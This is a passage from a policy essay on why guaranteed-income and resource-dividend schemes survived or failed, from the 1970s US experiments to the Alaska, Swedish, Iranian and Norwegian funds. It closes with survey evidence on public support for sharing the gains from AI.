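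The New Jersey trial provided some evidence of a small labour response while the bill was before senators. Checking whether that evidence changed their minds is one way to tell the two theories apart.

### How the trials entered the debate

Early in 1970 the White House pressed the New Jersey researchers for results that might help the plan. They protested that it was too soon, because some families had been receiving payments for only a few months. In one account by Levine and colleagues, the resulting report showed very moderate reductions in work. In another, it was used to claim that there were none.

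The early figures won over few opponents. Members of Congress who had demanded them criticised them as premature. Williams asked Congress's auditors to investigate whether families were collecting welfare on top of the trial's payments, and wanted access to the families' files. David Kershaw, who ran the trial, spent almost all his time in the office to keep investigators from breaking the promise of confidentiality. The episode gives Steensland's theory some support, because reassurance about work made so little difference, but senators also had good reason to distrust a rushed report. The episode also did lasting harm, because once the plan's supporters had suggested that a guarantee would not reduce work, even the small reductions in the final results looked like a defeat.

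The trials entered political debate again under President Jimmy Carter, who in 1977 proposed the Program for Better Jobs and Income, which combined an NIT with up to 1.4 million public jobs. A family of four would have received $4,200 a year if the government expected no adult in it to work, and $2,300 if it expected one to. Carter's plan separated these two kinds of families more clearly than Nixon's had, and it did even worse in Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost several times what the administration had said, and neither the full House nor the full Senate ever voted on it.

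Results from Seattle and Denver became public while Congress was considering the plan. Widerquist's *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s* collects the newspaper coverage. The news agency UPI reported that adults "might abandon efforts to find work", although the main finding was that people took longer to find their next job. The Rocky Mountain News wrote that the payments sapped the desire to work, and one headline read "Guaranteed Income Against Work Ethic". Almost no articles explained that the reductions in work applied to people with low incomes and would be much smaller across the whole workforce. In one simulation based on the Gary trial, a 4.5% fall in work among participants became a 1.6% fall nationally.

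Widerquist, who supports basic income, complains that newspapers got facts wrong and treated any fall in work as a bad thing. His first complaint is stronger. The factual errors are hard to excuse, but whether a fall in work is bad is a value judgement, and many taxpayers share the newspapers' view. The official record also didn't settle how large the fall was. The Finance Committee's 1978 collection of research included both the "small" and the "large" reading of the New Jersey results, so a senator could quote either.

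The marriage finding did more damage. In November 1978 Moynihan, by then a senator, held hearings at which researchers reported that break-ups had risen by more than half among Black and white couples, an estimate that later work has largely undermined. He told Congress that the scientists had been wrong and withdrew his support for a guaranteed income. Robinson Hollister, one of the New Jersey researchers, says the finding helped defeat Carter's plan, but the hearings came too late to affect it because congressional leaders had given up on the bill by that summer. The hearings mattered more afterward, because a guaranteed income had lost its best-known defender in Congress.

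Moynihan is also one of the few politicians the trials persuaded, and the result that persuaded him was the least reliable. The historian Alice O'Connor, writing with Levine and colleagues, adds that the experiments led Congress to require antipoverty programmes to prove their worth before it would pass them, a test few other kinds of spending face.

### Four later cases

More recent governments have enacted, tested or put to a vote several schemes that paid people without requiring them to have a job. Four of them ended or failed in different ways:

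| | What it offered | How it ended | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's pilot | Up to C$16,989 a year for a single person, minus half of earnings | A new provincial government cancelled it in July 2018 | Cost and discouragement of work |
| Expanded US child tax credit | $3,000 or $3,600 a year per child | It expired in December 2021, after the House had voted 220–213 to extend it | Cost, inflation and the lack of a work requirement |
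| Italy's Citizens' Income | Up to €780 a month for a single tenant | A new national government replaced it in 2023 | Payments to people able to work |
| Hamburg's pilot | Monthly payments to 2,000 residents for three years | Voters rejected it in October 2025 by 62.7% to 37.3% | Opposition from every party but the Left |

Ontario's Liberal government started its trial in 2017 with about 4,000 recipients in and around Hamilton, Thunder Bay and Lindsay. The Progressive Conservatives said before the 2018 election that they would let it finish. They won in June and cancelled it within weeks, without a vote in the legislature, and the last payments went out in March 2019. The minister responsible called the programme unsustainable before there were any results on work. The trial was meant to last three years but began a year before an election, so finishing it depended on the next government's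 support.

The American child credit was a much larger programme. Congress expanded it in March 2021 as part of a pandemic relief law that passed the Senate by 50 to 49. The law raised the existing credit of $2,000 per child and, for the first time, gave the full amount to parents with little or no income. From July to December, about 36 million families received monthly payments of up to $300 per child. Democrats needed all 50 of their senators to extend the expansion, but Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused. He objected to the size of the wider bill that contained the extension, and he had wanted parents to work in return for the credit.

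Child poverty, by the official measure that counts such benefits, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid ended too. Studies of the monthly payments mostly found no clear fall in parents' work, but the payments still ended. The older credit, which gives little to parents with low earnings, remained. In 2025 a Republican Congress raised it to $2,200 and linked it to inflation.

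Italy's scheme was called a basic income, but it paid only poor households, reduced the payment sharply as they earned more, and required adults who could work to accept help finding a job. The Five Star Movement had campaigned on it in 2018 and won 33% of the vote, the most of any party. Giorgia Meloni campaigned against it in 2022, when her coalition won 44%. Her government then divided the recipients. Poor households with a child, a disabled person or someone aged 60 or over could move to a new benefit. Most other adults could claim €350 a month for up to a year if they joined training or similar activities. In July 2023 about 169,000 households learned by text message that their payments were stopping. The Italian case is a clear example of what Steensland described in the United States.

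Hamburg voters rejected a basic income pilot in a referendum. The official count, the Statistisches Amt für Hamburg und Schleswig-Holstein's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide "Hamburg testet Grundeinkommen" und "Hamburger Zukunftsentscheid"* (2025), gives 212,680 votes for the pilot and 357,619 against. The proposal fell short of both the majority and the 262,609 votes in favour that it needed to pass.

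Almost exactly the same people voted that day on a second proposal, for stricter climate targets, and approved it with 53.2%. Neither low turnout, nor a general reluctance to spend money, nor the city government's opposition can therefore explain the whole defeat. According to osna.fm's *Hamburg Votes for Climate Action, Rejects Basic Income*, the governing Social Democrats and Greens and every other party except the Left opposed both proposals, though the Greens' state branch backed the climate one. The climate proposal also had a stronger campaign. Mehr Demokratie (2025), a group that promotes referendums, lists an alliance including environmental organisations behind it and a single association behind the pilot. Some voters who might accept a basic income may also have seen no point in another small trial, which was all the pilot proposal offered.

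Some American state legislatures have also opposed income experiments, and since 2023 states including Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have banned local guaranteed-income programmes.

### What separated the survivors

The clearest difference between the programmes that lasted and those that were rejected or ended is whether they covered jobless adults who could work. Supplemental Security Income and the Earned Income Tax Credit exclude these adults, and both have survived many changes of government. Nixon's plan, Ontario's pilot, the expanded child credit and Italy's scheme all included them. When Congress and the Italian parliament cut back, they kept paying people outside this group.

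This pattern has exceptions elsewhere. Many European countries have paid child allowances for decades whether or not the parents work. Most European Union members also support poor adults who can work, usually on condition that they look for a job. American voters and senators may be unusually strict, or most people may be satisfied as long as recipients have to look for work.

The legal default mattered too. The child credit would end unless Congress voted to keep it, so a single senator in the majority could stop it by withholding support. If the 2021 law had been permanent, opponents would have needed to pass a repeal. Permanent programs are harder to abolish, but they can still be repealed, as Italy's was.

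The child credit went to most American families with children and still lapsed. This is some evidence against the argument, often made by supporters of universal payments, that a programme is politically secure once it reaches the middle class. But the monthly payments lasted only six months, so families had little time to build their budgets around the money or organise to defend it.

These few cases cannot establish which feature caused a scheme to survive. Supplemental Security Income paid groups that the public favoured, relieved the states of a cost, replaced existing programmes and had no expiry date, and any of these might have been enough. Chance also played a part. If one more senator had supported extending it in 2021, the child credit would have continued for at least another year, and people might now cite it as evidence that generous payments last.

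None of these decisions came during a long period when many capable people could not find work. The pandemic came closest, when Congress paid parents regardless of their earnings and then stopped as jobs returned. Lasting displacement by AI could change who legislators think should get support without working, because a 50-year-old accountant whose skills no employer wants is in much the same position as someone too ill to work. Legislators have not usually seen displaced workers that way while other jobs were available.

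## How public funds and resource dividends have lasted

Ordinary taxes funded most of the schemes that legislators cut back, so opponents could ask what the recipients had done to earn the money. The argument for paying people from shared property is that they own part of it, and shareholders aren't expected to look for work in return for their dividends. Alaska, Sweden, Iran and Norway have tried to share the returns on oil or company profits, though only Alaska and Iran sent money to individuals.

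### Alaska: a protected fund and an unprotected dividend

In 1976, a year before Alaska's main oil pipeline opened, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and lease income must go into it. The state may invest this principal only in income-producing assets, and spending it would take another constitutional amendment. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund, argued that money from a resource that runs out belonged to future Alaskans as well as living ones. He also wanted to keep politicians from wasting it.

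The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the fund's income. In 1980 legislators voted to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. A resident since 1959 would have received about twenty times as much as someone with one year of residence. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated equal protection, so the legislature switched to equal payments, now the dividend's best-known feature. The first payments, of $1,000 each, went out in June 1982.

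A formula based on the fund's investment income then set the amount:

dividend = 50% × 21% × net income over five years ÷ number of eligible residents

If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 21% of that would be $4.2 billion. Half of this, $2.1 billion, would pay about $3,300 to each of 630,000 people. Using five years of income made the payments vary less from year to year, but the formula did not adjust them for inflation. Under the formula, they ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

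The popularity of Alaska's dividend protected it for more than three decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget. The plan would have guaranteed dividends of at least $1,700 a person for two years and about $1,340 after that, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*.

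Then oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, leaving a large budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each resident received $1,022. The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have required a three-quarters vote.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently reserve the fund's income for dividends, so that a governor could not veto them. The state supreme court ruled against them. Justice Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, explained that the constitution forbids setting aside revenue for a particular purpose because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to reconsider all spending each year. The 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not money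 coming out, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Legislators had voted the money every year since 1982, and the dividend had seemed automatic only because governors let the payments through until 2016.

### What the legislature did next

In 2018 Alaska's legislature limited its yearly withdrawal from the Permanent Fund to 5.25% of the fund's average value, later 5%, but did not change the dividend formula (Bailey 2018, *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill*). The withdrawal pays for both dividends and public services, so larger dividends now leave less money for services such as schools and police. Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and the fund supplies more than 60% of the general budget, according to the Juneau Independent.

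| Year | Dividend | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | A fixed sum |
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2000 | $1,964 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284, including energy relief | Legislature's choice |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature's choice |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 energy relief | Legislature's choice |

The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation (Stone, 2025, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). Excluding the relief payment, the 2026 dividend was worth even less in real terms. The unused formula would have paid roughly $3,800 per person (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*). Paying that to the roughly 674,000 people in the state's budget estimate would have cost about $2.6 billion, nearly two-thirds of the $4 billion withdrawal. The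 $1,000 dividend cost $674 million, about a sixth of the withdrawal.

Alaska's dividend has lasted 44 years, but residents now get about a quarter of the amount set by the formula. The state cut it because it was short of money for other things. Concern about work had little to do with the cuts, since total employment had held up. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise of full dividends and repeatedly requested them, but the legislature would not drain the state's savings to pay them. Voters still have some influence. The Chilkat Valley News noted in 2025 that legislators had approved larger dividends in election years since 2020.

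Cutting an equal dividend works like taxing every recipient the same amount. A family of four that receives $1,000 a person instead of $3,800 loses $11,200, whether it earns $40,000 or $400,000. Keithley (2026), a campaigner for larger dividends, complains in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* that the cuts spare rich residents, non-residents and oil companies from paying for the government. He is right that the cuts take the largest share of income from poor families. But those families also use the schools and health services that the money supports, so the fair comparison is with an income tax that raises the same amount.

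### Could a stronger rule protect the dividend?

The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), which manages the investments, valued the fund at $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026. About $73.8 billion was principal, including gains on investments not yet sold. The other $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend with a simple majority vote.

Even the principal has no automatic protection against inflation. Legislators are supposed to move money into it from the reserve to offset rising prices, but they approved no transfer in fiscal year 2026. At 3% inflation, the $59.4 billion that the corporation counts as permanent savings would need about $1.8 billion a year to keep its value.

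The corporation wants to merge the two accounts, extend constitutional protection to 95% of the fund and guarantee a yearly withdrawal. The legislature would still decide how to divide the withdrawal, so the change would protect the fund but not the dividend. Keithley opposes merging the accounts without other changes. He argues that a merger would let the state keep spending when earnings fell short, by drawing on principal that is now protected.

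Voters may soon decide the question. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the November 2026 election for governor with 50.8% of the vote, according to *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* (Bickerton, 2026). He intends to seek an amendment on the fund and, according to Keithley, would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider compromise that included new revenue.

How well that would protect dividends depends on the wording. As a legislator, Kreiss-Tomkins sponsored a measure whose 2022 draft would have required the legislature to pay dividends under a formula set in ordinary law. This would prevent a governor from vetoing the dividend, but a later legislature could rewrite the formula. Keithley wants the constitution to reserve half of each withdrawal for dividends, which would come to just under $3,000 a person in 2026. That would be much safer for recipients,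 but it would have taken about $1.3 billion more from the 2026 budget than the $1,000 dividend did, and the state, which has no income tax, would have had to find that money elsewhere.

### Sweden: shares in place of wages

Sweden's wage-earner funds are the closest precedent for taking equity from successful firms. They grew out of a problem with the unions' wage policy. The main trade union confederation, LO, bargained for similar pay for similar work, however profitable the employer. Weak firms had to pay the going rate or close, while the most profitable firms paid less than they could have afforded, which made their shareholders richer.

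In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, proposed a remedy. Each year, larger firms would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds that the unions controlled. The money would stay in the company, where it could pay for new machinery, but the existing owners would hold a shrinking part of the company:

existing owners' part after n years = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × r)ⁿ

A firm whose yearly profit is 10% of its value would add 2% to its shares each year, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. At 20%, this would take about 18 years. The most profitable companies would therefore come under union ownership first.

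LO adopted the plan in 1976. Business owners fought it as a threat to private ownership, because it would eventually have taken control of their companies rather than just some of their income, as an ordinary tax would. The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, were uneasy about the plan and lost power that autumn after 44 years in government, though a dispute over nuclear energy also hurt them.

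They returned to office in 1982 and enacted a much weaker version, which began in 1984. Five regional funds used money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll levy to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold 8% or more of the votes in a listed company, contributions would end after 1990, and part of the return went to the public pension system. Opposition remained strong, and tens of thousands of people marched against the funds in Stockholm in October 1983. During the final parliamentary debate, a press photographer photographed the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, who was defending the funds, as he wrote a rude verse about them.

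The funds ended up owning only a few per cent of the Swedish stock market. A centre-right government took office after the 1991 election and abolished them, and much of the money went to new research foundations. The Social Democrats regained power in 1994 but did not bring the funds back.

The compromise dropped most of what Meidner wanted, but nearly all of his opponents still opposed it. Few people defended the funds, because no Swede received a payment from them. Retirees could not tell what the funds added to their pensions, while every large shareholder knew what they might lose. Because so much of the fight was over control, the Swedish case is weaker evidence about non-voting shares that pay dividends to every citizen. Owners would resist those too, but they would have less to fear because the shares would not threaten their control, and the dividends would give the public more reason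 to defend the policy.

### Iran: cash in place of cheap fuel

Iran had long shared its oil wealth by selling fuel cheaply at home, which most helped people who could afford to use a lot of it. In December 2010 the government raised bread and energy prices to between two and nine times their previous level and began paying compensation in cash. About 70 million people each received 455,000 rials a month. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) puts this at 28% of median household income per person. Their summary for the International Growth Centre, *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*, reports that after higher energy bills the payments came to 44% of income for the poorest fifth of households and 3% for the richest.

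Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no fall in hours worked or in the share of people working or looking for work, although critics had said the money made poor people idle. About 30% of households had registered too late for the first three months of payments, so the researchers compared their work during those months with that of households already receiving the money. They also checked whether people worked less where the payments made up more of the household's budget. Women and self-employed men worked slightly more, perhaps because the cash paid for child care, transport or business supplies.

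The first comparison is a weak test of a lasting income because the late households knew their money was coming, although many could not easily borrow against it and so probably could not have taken time off early. The second comparison has to separate the effect of the payments from everything else that affected rich and poor households differently in those years. Still, the payments were very large for poor families, so a mass exit from work should have been visible. Iran funded the payments by raising prices it had held artificially low, so the study does not show what would happen if a government funded them by taxing wages.

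Inflation cut the value of Iran's payment, which critics had been unable to do. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials while consumer prices more than tripled by 2018, so it lost about two-thirds of its value without a vote. When President Hassan Rouhani openly proposed ending the programme in his 2018 budget, parliament overruled him. The IGC summary suggests that his announcement may have helped set off that winter's street protests. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments for all but the richest tenth when it cut a subsidy for imported food, and rapid inflation began to erode those too.

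### Norway: a fund without a dividend

Norway puts the state's entire net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests only abroad. It made the first deposit in 1996, and by late 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government spends the fund's expected return after inflation, which it now estimates at 3% a year, through the state budget rather than paying it directly to citizens. This money covers roughly a fifth to a quarter of government spending.

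Norway's parliament adopted the spending limit as a guideline in 2001, and a simple majority could drop it. Governments have exceeded it in emergencies such as the pandemic, but successive coalitions have kept to it over the long run. One reason is that Norway also has high taxes on income and consumption, so a finance minister who needs money can raise a tax or trim a programme. In Alaska, governors who need money consider cutting the dividend first.

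| | Alaska | Sweden | Iran | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of revenue | At least a quarter of mineral royalties, then invested | Tax on high profits and payroll levy | Higher fuel and bread prices | All the state's net oil and gas income, then invested |
| Legal protection | Constitution for the principal, a yearly vote for the dividend | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Ordinary law and a spending guideline |
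| Who receives | Nearly every resident, equally | Pension system | Nearly everyone at first | State budget |
| Link to prices | None | No individual payment | None | Spending set by return after inflation |
| Organised opponents | Legislators who prefer to fund services | Employers and centre-right parties | Critics worried about idleness and cost | None of weight, though parties argue over how much to spend |

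Norway's fund has thrived without constitutional protection, so such protection cannot explain which schemes lasted. Norway also has no individual payment for politicians to cut, but parliament decides how to spend the money, so a person who loses a job to automation gets help only if public services or benefits provide it. A dividend reaches that person directly and gives them a reason to defend it, but politicians can easily shrink it.

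### Why AI firms are harder to tap than oil fields

Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, and they keep drilling there because the oil can't be moved. Alaska's position was even simpler because the state owned the land and charged royalties. A government usually starts with no stake in an AI company, so to get a share of the profits it has to tax the company, buy shares or require the company to hand them over. The last option faces the kind of opponents who defeated Meidner's plan.

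AI firms can also move more of their business. A company can transfer its patents and profits to a low-tax country and copy a trained model there in hours. Data centres are harder to move once built, but a firm can build the next one elsewhere. Customers are the hardest to move, so a company could escape a levy on AI sales within a country only by giving up that market. The levy would also reach foreign firms, but customers would pay part of it through higher prices, making it a less precise way to tax the owners' gains.

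Another weakness of Meidner's method is that it takes a percentage of profits, and a fast-growing AI company may report none for years while its shares become extremely valuable. A rule based on the number of shares would avoid this, but it would take property from investors before they had made any profit.

The asset behind a fund can also lose its value. Oil prices often recover after a fall, but a company that falls behind a competitor may never recover. Alaska and Norway reduce this risk by investing oil money in shares of thousands of companies. A public fund for AI could likewise buy shares across the whole stock market, which would protect it if today's leading AI companies failed. However, it would then own only a small part of whichever firm succeeded, and nothing of firms that stayed private. If competition made AI cheap, the fund would gain little from it, but people would also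 need the fund's help less.

Timing may matter as much as the type of asset. Alaskans created their fund before most of the oil money arrived, when no one yet depended on it. Meidner, by contrast, wanted a share of companies that already had powerful owners. If a government claimed a share of future AI profits early, fewer people would stand to lose, though some investors have already paid for those profits in the price of their shares.

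## What surveys show about who is thought to deserve a share

Votes on income schemes reflect opinions of parties, taxes and timing as well as of the idea itself, but surveys can separate these. They measure legitimacy by asking whether people support a scheme, whether they think the recipients have a fair claim to the money, and whether they would still accept the scheme if taxes rose or recipients had to work. The questions about taxes and work requirements are closest to the choice people would face in practice, but many polls omit them.

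### What gives someone a claim

In 2016 and 2017 the European Social Survey asked about 44,000 people in 23 countries what governments owe to different groups. *The Past, Present and Future of European Welfare Attitudes* (Meuleman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) explains much of the pattern in their answers with four standards: how badly people need help (need), whether they are to blame for their situation (control), what they have contributed (reciprocity) and whether they belong to the community (identity).

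Old people rate well on all four criteria. Outside western Europe, average support for making the government responsible for their living standards generally exceeded 8 out of 10. Support was lower for the unemployed, with country averages between 5.9 and 7.7, partly because some people blame them for being out of work.

Most Europeans would still let unemployed people keep at least part of their benefit after turning down a job. The survey described a person who loses a job, claims unemployment benefit and then turns down another job because it pays a lot less. About 26% of respondents would let the person keep the whole benefit, 34% would take away a small part, 21% about half and 19% all of it. Nixon's plan, which would have reduced but not stopped a family's payment when a parent refused work, was close to the most popular answer.

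By these standards, an accountant who loses a job to AI after 20 years of work has a strong claim. A school leaver who cannot find a first job is equally blameless but has contributed little. A person who could find work but prefers not to has the weakest claim. Steensland's account of American welfare politics relies on similar distinctions.

A dividend is based on ownership, so the right to it does not depend on need or effort. If citizens own part of what produces the money, someone who prefers not to work has the same right to it as someone who works.

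Identity still matters when gains are shared through ownership, because someone has to decide who the owners are. Only 9% of Europeans surveyed would give immigrants the same social rights as citizens on arrival. Another 43% would first require immigrants to work and pay taxes for at least a year, and 29% would require them to become citizens.

### How the question changes the answer

The European Social Survey also asked about a universal basic income (UBI), described as a monthly payment that would cover essential living costs, go to everyone whether or not they worked, replace many other benefits and be "paid for by taxes". Support ranged from 33.9% in Norway to 80.4% in Lithuania, and was generally higher in more unequal countries. Meuleman and colleagues infer that people welcome a basic income more as an improvement on weak welfare systems than as a replacement for good ones.

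American polls also differ, though by less. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 71* (2020), 45% of respondents favoured and 54% opposed a federal payment of roughly $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, working or not. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 36% to 23%. Verasight's *More Americans support Universal Basic Income than oppose it* (2023) reports 60% agreement on a question that did not mention an amount, work or cost. The polls differ in date and answer options as well as wording, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to any one phrase.

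A British survey for the University of Bath isolates the effect of cost better. In Ipsos' *Universal Basic Income Research* (2017), the same 1,111 adults judged a basic income four times:

| What the basic income would involve | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No cost mentioned | 49% | 26% |
| Higher taxes | 30% | 40% |
| Cuts in welfare benefits | 37% | 30% |
| Higher taxes and cuts in benefits | 22% | 47% |

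More than half of the initial support disappeared when the question included both costs. Respondents saw the versions side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences, but a similar pattern appeared in a 2016 Canadian poll. Canadians tended to like the principle but not a tax increase to pay for it, according to BIEN's *UK citizens tend to support UBI until funding mechanism specified, survey finds* (2017).

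People object less to taxes that they expect others to pay. When Ipsos asked how the government should mainly fund a basic income, 34% chose wealth taxes and 12% chose income tax. Rincón (2022) likewise found more support when people on higher incomes would pay. This favours schemes that tax AI companies or their owners, though support could fall once voters hear that customers or pension funds might bear some of the cost.

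Conditions reduced opposition more than they increased support. In the Ipsos survey, 57% backed a payment limited to people on low incomes, and 52% backed one limited to pensioners and people who were working, training or volunteering. Opposition to these versions was 17% and 18%, compared with 26% for the unconditional payment. Only 35% supported a scheme restricted to people aged 18 to 24 who were working or studying, although AI may already be affecting this age group.

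Some supporters also doubt that the government could afford a basic income. In YouGov's *What do Britons think of universal basic income in 2024?* (2024), 46% supported a basic income and 33% opposed it, but only 23% thought the government could afford one, down from 35% two years earlier. AI could ease this doubt by making the country richer, but only if voters believed that the government would collect enough of the gains.

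### Does naming AI make people more generous?

Most polls about AI ask everyone about job losses from AI and compare support for different remedies. This shows what people want done, but not whether they are more generous when AI causes the job loss than when something else does. A good experiment would test this by describing the same laid-off worker to everyone but randomly varying the cause, such as AI, foreign competition or bad management. Respondents would then choose between cash, retraining and limits on the technology.

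The nearest comparison comes from two older American polls. The Washington Examiner's *Just 26% of American voters support a universal basic income* reports that 26% backed $1,000 a month in an NPR/Marist poll, while 48% had backed a basic income in a Gallup poll the year before. Gallup described it as help for people who lose jobs because of advances in AI and didn't give an amount, so either difference could explain the higher support.

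The Ipsos survey gives little reason to think automation is an unusually persuasive argument for a basic income. It convinced 63% of respondents, about as many as the argument that a basic income would reduce bureaucracy (62%) and fewer than the argument that it would reward unpaid work such as caring (79%).

Polls that compare remedies usually find that people prefer help tied to work. In July 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked American voters about taxing AI companies to pay for different programmes. Support was 74% for training displaced workers, 74% for creating jobs, 70% for expanding unemployment insurance and 59% for a UBI. The tax was the same each time, so it cannot explain the 15-point gap between training and a UBI.

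A much larger poll found a similar pattern. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), from the advocacy group CSAIP, measured support for 79 economic policies after respondents had read short arguments for and against each one. CSAIP reports that 61 had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxes, income support or ownership.

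Mentioning AI did not obviously increase support for policies in that poll. Of the 48 policies that mentioned it, 31 had majority support, so 30 of the other 31 must have had it too. Some of the policies that did not mention AI were familiar ideas included for comparison, so that group may have been more popular for other reasons.

Working with CSAIP, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where machines did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the largest group wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the AI systems and robots. But respondents preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income. Even among young people and non-voters, fewer than 30% thought it would be good to leave most work to AI and pursue their own interests.

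ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology think tank, criticizes Blue Rose, pointing out that another of the firm's AI reports ends by identifying which messages increase support for Democrats. The wording of some questions supports this criticism. A 2026 poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* asked respondents to choose between help for workers who lose jobs to AI and incentives for innovation "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs", and nearly 60% chose help for workers. The preference for jobs over cash is more credible because the Data for Progress results agree with it, and because a partisan pollster looking for an attack on AI companies had no obvious reason to produce it.

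Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found slightly more support for cash than for retraining. A tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans was selected by 39.9% of respondents. Retraining came second with 37.3%, a gap within the margin of error, and 17.7% selected a ban on AI. Respondents could select as many of the seven ideas as they liked, so choosing the dividend did not rule out choosing retraining.

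Retraining is popular, but it works only when there are other jobs to train for, and that assumption is the most likely to fail if transformative AI can do nearly everything. Guaranteed public jobs would avoid that problem, but the government would have to find work that people considered worth doing.

### The argument that everyone helped to build AI

The AI Pledge for Humanity calls for a permanent, unconditional income as a "dividend from our shared technological inheritance". More than 1,000 people have signed it, including the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Vernon Smith. Developers trained AI on writing, pictures and music made by people everywhere, and they relied on taxpayer-funded discoveries. The argument is that everyone should receive part of what AI earns because its abilities come from everyone.

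In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 46% said that AI's benefits should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and only 13% as payment for the use of personal data. In Europe, compensation for lost jobs was narrowly the most common reason. The participants were internet users, two-thirds of them under 35, so the figures do not represent the world's population.

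One objection is that the argument also applies outside AI. A drug company relies on centuries of chemistry, and a well-paid surgeon relies on knowledge that others discovered. If inherited knowledge creates a debt, they owe it too, and a general tax would be fairer than a levy on AI. A supporter could accept this, or reply that AI companies differ because they copied actual works on an enormous scale.

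Knowledge also differs from oil. Alaska owned the oil under its land, and oil is gone once burned, whereas training a model on an encyclopaedia leaves it intact for the next reader. Its writers lose out only if the model takes their customers or jobs, which is a reason to compensate the writers who lose them more than others.

The common inheritance argument also doesn't settle how much the public is owed. Investors paid for the chips, electricity and engineers, and people already get something back when they use AI cheaply or for free, so the argument could support a public stake of 5% as easily as one of 50%. It also doesn't justify paying only Americans, since much of the training material came from other countries. It is more useful for denying that the owners deserve all the gains than for deciding how to divide them.

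The Collective Intelligence Project's respondents also tended to favor need over equal payments. If money were limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. Many people seem to accept common inheritance as a reason to share the gains but prefer to divide them by need.

Supporters also hope that calling a payment a dividend will avoid the stigma of welfare. A fair test would offer two randomly assigned groups payments with the same amount, funding and rules but different names. The surveys on AI dividends do not do this. Alaskans' strong defence of their dividend in 1999 is better evidence, but by then they had been receiving it for 17 years, so they may have cared more about keeping the money than about what it was called.

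### Half the stock of AI companies

In July 2026 news outlets reported that almost 70% of Americans wanted AI companies to give the public half their stock. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which names no outside sponsor. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults online on 18 and 19 June and weighted the sample to match the population, but only half of the respondents answered the question that produced this figure.

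In one survey, 849 people read that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% were in favour. The other 841 read the same question with Bernie Sanders named as the senator, and 64% were in favour. A five-point gap between groups of this size is close to the largest that chance would be likely to produce. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, was among the journalists who attributed the 69% to the whole sample.

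Support was broad but mild. When the question left out Sanders's name, 21% strongly supported the transfer and 48% somewhat supported it. The question had no "not sure" option. On three other questions in the survey that included one, between 33% and 56% of people chose it, so many of those who "somewhat" supported the transfer may have had no opinion before Verasight asked.

The question also mentioned no drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists several that opponents would raise, including property rights and the danger of discouraging investment. People whose pensions hold AI shares might also object once they learned that the transfer would reduce the value of their savings. When Meidner proposed a slower transfer in Sweden, business owners fought it for years, and a one-sentence question cannot show how such a campaign would affect public opinion.

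How the owner is described may also matter. Opinion Today (2026) reports that a CNBC poll published in July found voters wary of government ownership in companies. A "fund owned by the American public" sounds different from government ownership, although the government would have to create the fund and set its rules. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports another poll, commissioned by an advocate of public ownership, in which support for public ownership and operation of AI exceeded opposition only among Democratic voters.

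Support for basic income in surveys may not carry over to actual votes. In 2022 YouGov found that supporters outnumbered opponents by 20 points in Britain, and that support was slightly higher in Germany. Three years later, Hamburg's voters rejected even a pilot by 25 points. Hamburg does not necessarily represent Germany, and a pilot differs from a full basic income, but these voters had heard a campaign and their votes decided whether the pilot went ahead.

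### Would people trust the companies, or the government?

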